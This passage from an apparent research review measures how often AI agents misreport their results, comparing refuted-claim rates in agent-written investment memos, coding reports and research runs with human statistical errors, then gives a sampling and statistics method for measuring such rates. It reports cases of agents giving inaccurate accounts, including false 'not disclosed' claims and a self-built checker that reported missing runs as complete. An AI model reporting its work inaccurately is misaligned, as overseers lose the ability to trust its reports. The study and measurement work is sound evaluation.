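| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.94% | 68% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.56% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.28% | 43% |
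| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.11% | 47% |

Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of memos with errors, because its errors clustered the most. Its affected memos contained 3.02 refuted claims on average, compared with 1.41 to 1.57 for the other agents. Codex also wrongly stated that figures were "not disclosed", which the other agents almost never did. This mistake accounted for 132 of its 402 refuted claims. In one memo, Codex made it about Home Depot's comparable sales growth in three sections.

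Most of each agent's refuted claims were wrong numerical values, at 61% for Codex and 75% to 88% for the other agents. Wrong growth calculations accounted for another 6% to 25%.

How unverified claims are counted can reverse the ranking here too. Excluding claims that the program could not sensibly check, such as opinions, the share of claims refuted was 2.2% for Codex and 1.4% for Claude. If every unverified claim were also wrong, the rates would be 8.6% for Codex and 12.9% for Claude. Most unverified claims are probably not wrong, but the difference between the two agents is less certain than the refuted rates suggest.

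People reviewed 200 of the refuted claims and confirmed that 188 (94%) had been correctly refuted. The preprint also describes a similar review of claims labelled "verified" but leaves its main results blank, so the number of errors the program missed is unknown.

### Human-written papers

People also make mistakes when reporting statistics. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked 258,105 p-values from eight journals using a program called statcheck. It reads a test result written in the standard format, recalculates the p-value from the other reported numbers, and compares it with the reported p-value.

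Statcheck allows for rounding in the inputs. If an article reports $t(28) = 2.0$ and $p < 0.05$, recalculating from exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict the article. But the unrounded statistic could have been as high as 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

| | p-values | Articles with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 9.7% | 49.6% |
| Inconsistent in a way that changes statistical significance | 1.4% | 12.9% |

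The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the largest share of articles with an inconsistency, at 57.6%, but one of the lowest rates per p-value, at 9.0%. Its articles reported more p-values, so ranking journals only by the share of articles with an inconsistency would have made its reporting look unusually careless.

In 49 articles that people had also checked by hand, the program read only 67.5% of the results and found 7.2% of those inconsistent, compared with 4.3% in the manual check. The program's rate was higher mainly because it counted "p = .000" as an error.

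Statcheck also works without an execution record, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. An author who copied an entire test result from the wrong experiment would pass, because the numbers would still agree with one another. The study found a numerical inconsistency in half of the articles with readable results in respected journals, but it doesn't show whether people misreport their output more or less often than agents.

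### Which rates can be compared

| Source | Task | Models | Unit | Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (*DataSTORM*) | Reports on a conflict database | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Number | Result of the cited query | 10% unfaithful |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports on software work | Coding agents in everyday use | Report | Conversation and tool records | 37.24% with an unfaithful claim |
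| Lee and colleagues | Scientific papers | Nine agents | Paper | Code, logs and results | 63% with contradicted numbers |
| Fei and colleagues | Research projects | Eight agents | Run | Code, logs, data and report | 60.5% with untraceable claims |
| Luo and colleagues | Investment memos | Four agents | Claim | Company documents | 1.17% to 1.77% refuted |
| Luo and colleagues | Investment memos | Four agents | Memo | Company documents | 36.94% to 41.11% with a refuted claim |
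| Xu and colleagues | Coding tasks | HY4-preview | Question | Full execution record | 52.0% answerable from reports, 92.7% from the record |
| Nuijten and colleagues | Psychology articles | None (human authors) | p-value | Other numbers in the same result | 9.7% inconsistent |

Comparisons are most reliable between agents in the same study, because those agents were given the same tasks and scored by the same judge. Comparisons between rows are much less reliable, even when the units match.

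The rates for coding reports and investment memos were both about 40%, but a coding report had about 6 labelled claims and a memo about 50. Per claim, the coding agents' rate was more than ten times as high. Even the per-claim rates are only loosely comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted claims that went beyond the evidence, while Luo and colleagues counted only direct contradictions.

*DataSTORM*'s 10% and the memos' 1% to 2% are both shares of individual statements, but *DataSTORM* sampled only numbers, while the memos' total also includes descriptions, opinions and unresolved claims. The two studies of research agents found problems in about 60% of cases, but one counted numbers that contradicted the evidence and the other counted claims that had no supporting evidence.

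The measured rate also depends on what evidence the judge can see. Fei and colleagues compared two judges. The one limited to the transcript found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had identified, while the other found about 81%. A study with a weaker judge may therefore report fewer errors for the same agent. The published rates for misread tables count model responses, those for failed tool calls count deliberately broken calls, and VeriGraph's rate for grounded claims counts claims that a judge found supported, so none of these belong in the table.

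None of these studies gives a rate for an ordinary analysis agent working on a company's own spreadsheets. *DataSTORM* comes closest, but its interval is wide. A company that relies on such an agent will have to measure the rate itself.

### Measuring the rate in one's own system

1. **Define the error before looking at any reports.** Write down what counts as a claim, how much rounding to allow and when a statement goes beyond the evidence. Label faithfulness separately from correctness, so that a faithful report of a flawed analysis doesn't count as misreporting.

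2. **Sample reports at random.** Draw them from everything the agent produced in a period, including short and abandoned analyses, and keep the full record of each run. If important reports are rare, sample more of them and give them less weight in the overall rate.

3. **Check every claim in each sampled report if possible.** The rate per report requires this, because an unchecked claim may be the one that is wrong. If the reports are too long, check a random selection from each and weight the results:

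$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{N_i}{n_i} u_i}{\sum_i N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of claims in report $i$, $n_i$ is the number checked and $u_i$ is the number found unfaithful. Suppose one report has 10 claims and another has 90, and a checker examines 10 from each, finding two unfaithful claims in the short report and none in the long one. The unweighted rate is 10%, but weighting each report by its number of claims gives 2%.

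4. **Choose a large enough sample.** Estimating a rate of about 10% to within 3 points takes about 384 independent claims. Claims from the same report are not independent, so multiply this by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of claims per report and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors cluster, from 0 for not at all to 1 for reports that are entirely right or entirely wrong. With 20 claims per report and $\rho = 0.1$, the sample needs about 1,114 claims, or 56 reports.

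5. **Have two people label the claims separately.** Neither should see the other's verdict or an automatic checker's. Allow "unresolved" as a label, and have them settle disagreements by returning to the record. For each error, note its kind, whether it changes a conclusion and whether it makes the result look better or worse. Nuijten and colleagues found errors that changed the significance of a result in 1.56% of p-values reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as not significant. A similar imbalance in an agent's reports would suggest that its errors are not just carelessness.

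6. **Measure omissions from the other direction.** List the main results, failed runs and warnings in the record before reading the report, then count how many the report includes. The list should not come from the agent. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 built a program to check whether its experiments were complete, but based it on a schedule that already lacked four planned runs. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

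7. **Correct the rate if a model does most of the checking.** Test the model on claims that people have labelled, and measure its recall $r$ and its false-alarm rate $f$, which is the share of faithful claims that it flags. If it flags a share $q$ of all claims, the estimated error rate is:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

FaithDetector's scores imply that it flagged 19.7% of claims, with a recall of 87.0% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Correcting the flagged share for missed errors and false alarms gives 20.5%, the share of claims that annotators found to be wrong. This correction matters more when errors are rare. If only 2% of claims were wrong, the same detector would flag about 3.9% of all claims.

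8. **Calculate the interval by resampling whole reports.** Draw reports from the sample at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and recalculate the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Yang and colleagues used this method, with 2,000 repetitions, for FaithDetector's lead over the baseline. It keeps claims from the same report together, so the interval reflects clustering. If the sample contains no errors at all, this method gives an interval of zero width, and an exact binomial interval is better.

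9. **Repeat the measurement when the model, prompt or harness changes.** Run the old and new versions on the same tasks, several times each, and compare the results task by task. Otherwise, an easier batch of questions could look like an improvement in the agent.

The published result should include the share of claims that were unfaithful, the share of reports that contained an unfaithful claim, and the number of unresolved claims. For example, a company that checked all 1,200 claims in 60 reports might write: "We found 30 unfaithful claims (2.5%) and could not resolve 24 (2.0%), so between 2.5% and 4.5% of the claims we checked were unfaithful. At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 18 of the 60 reports (30%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 43%)."
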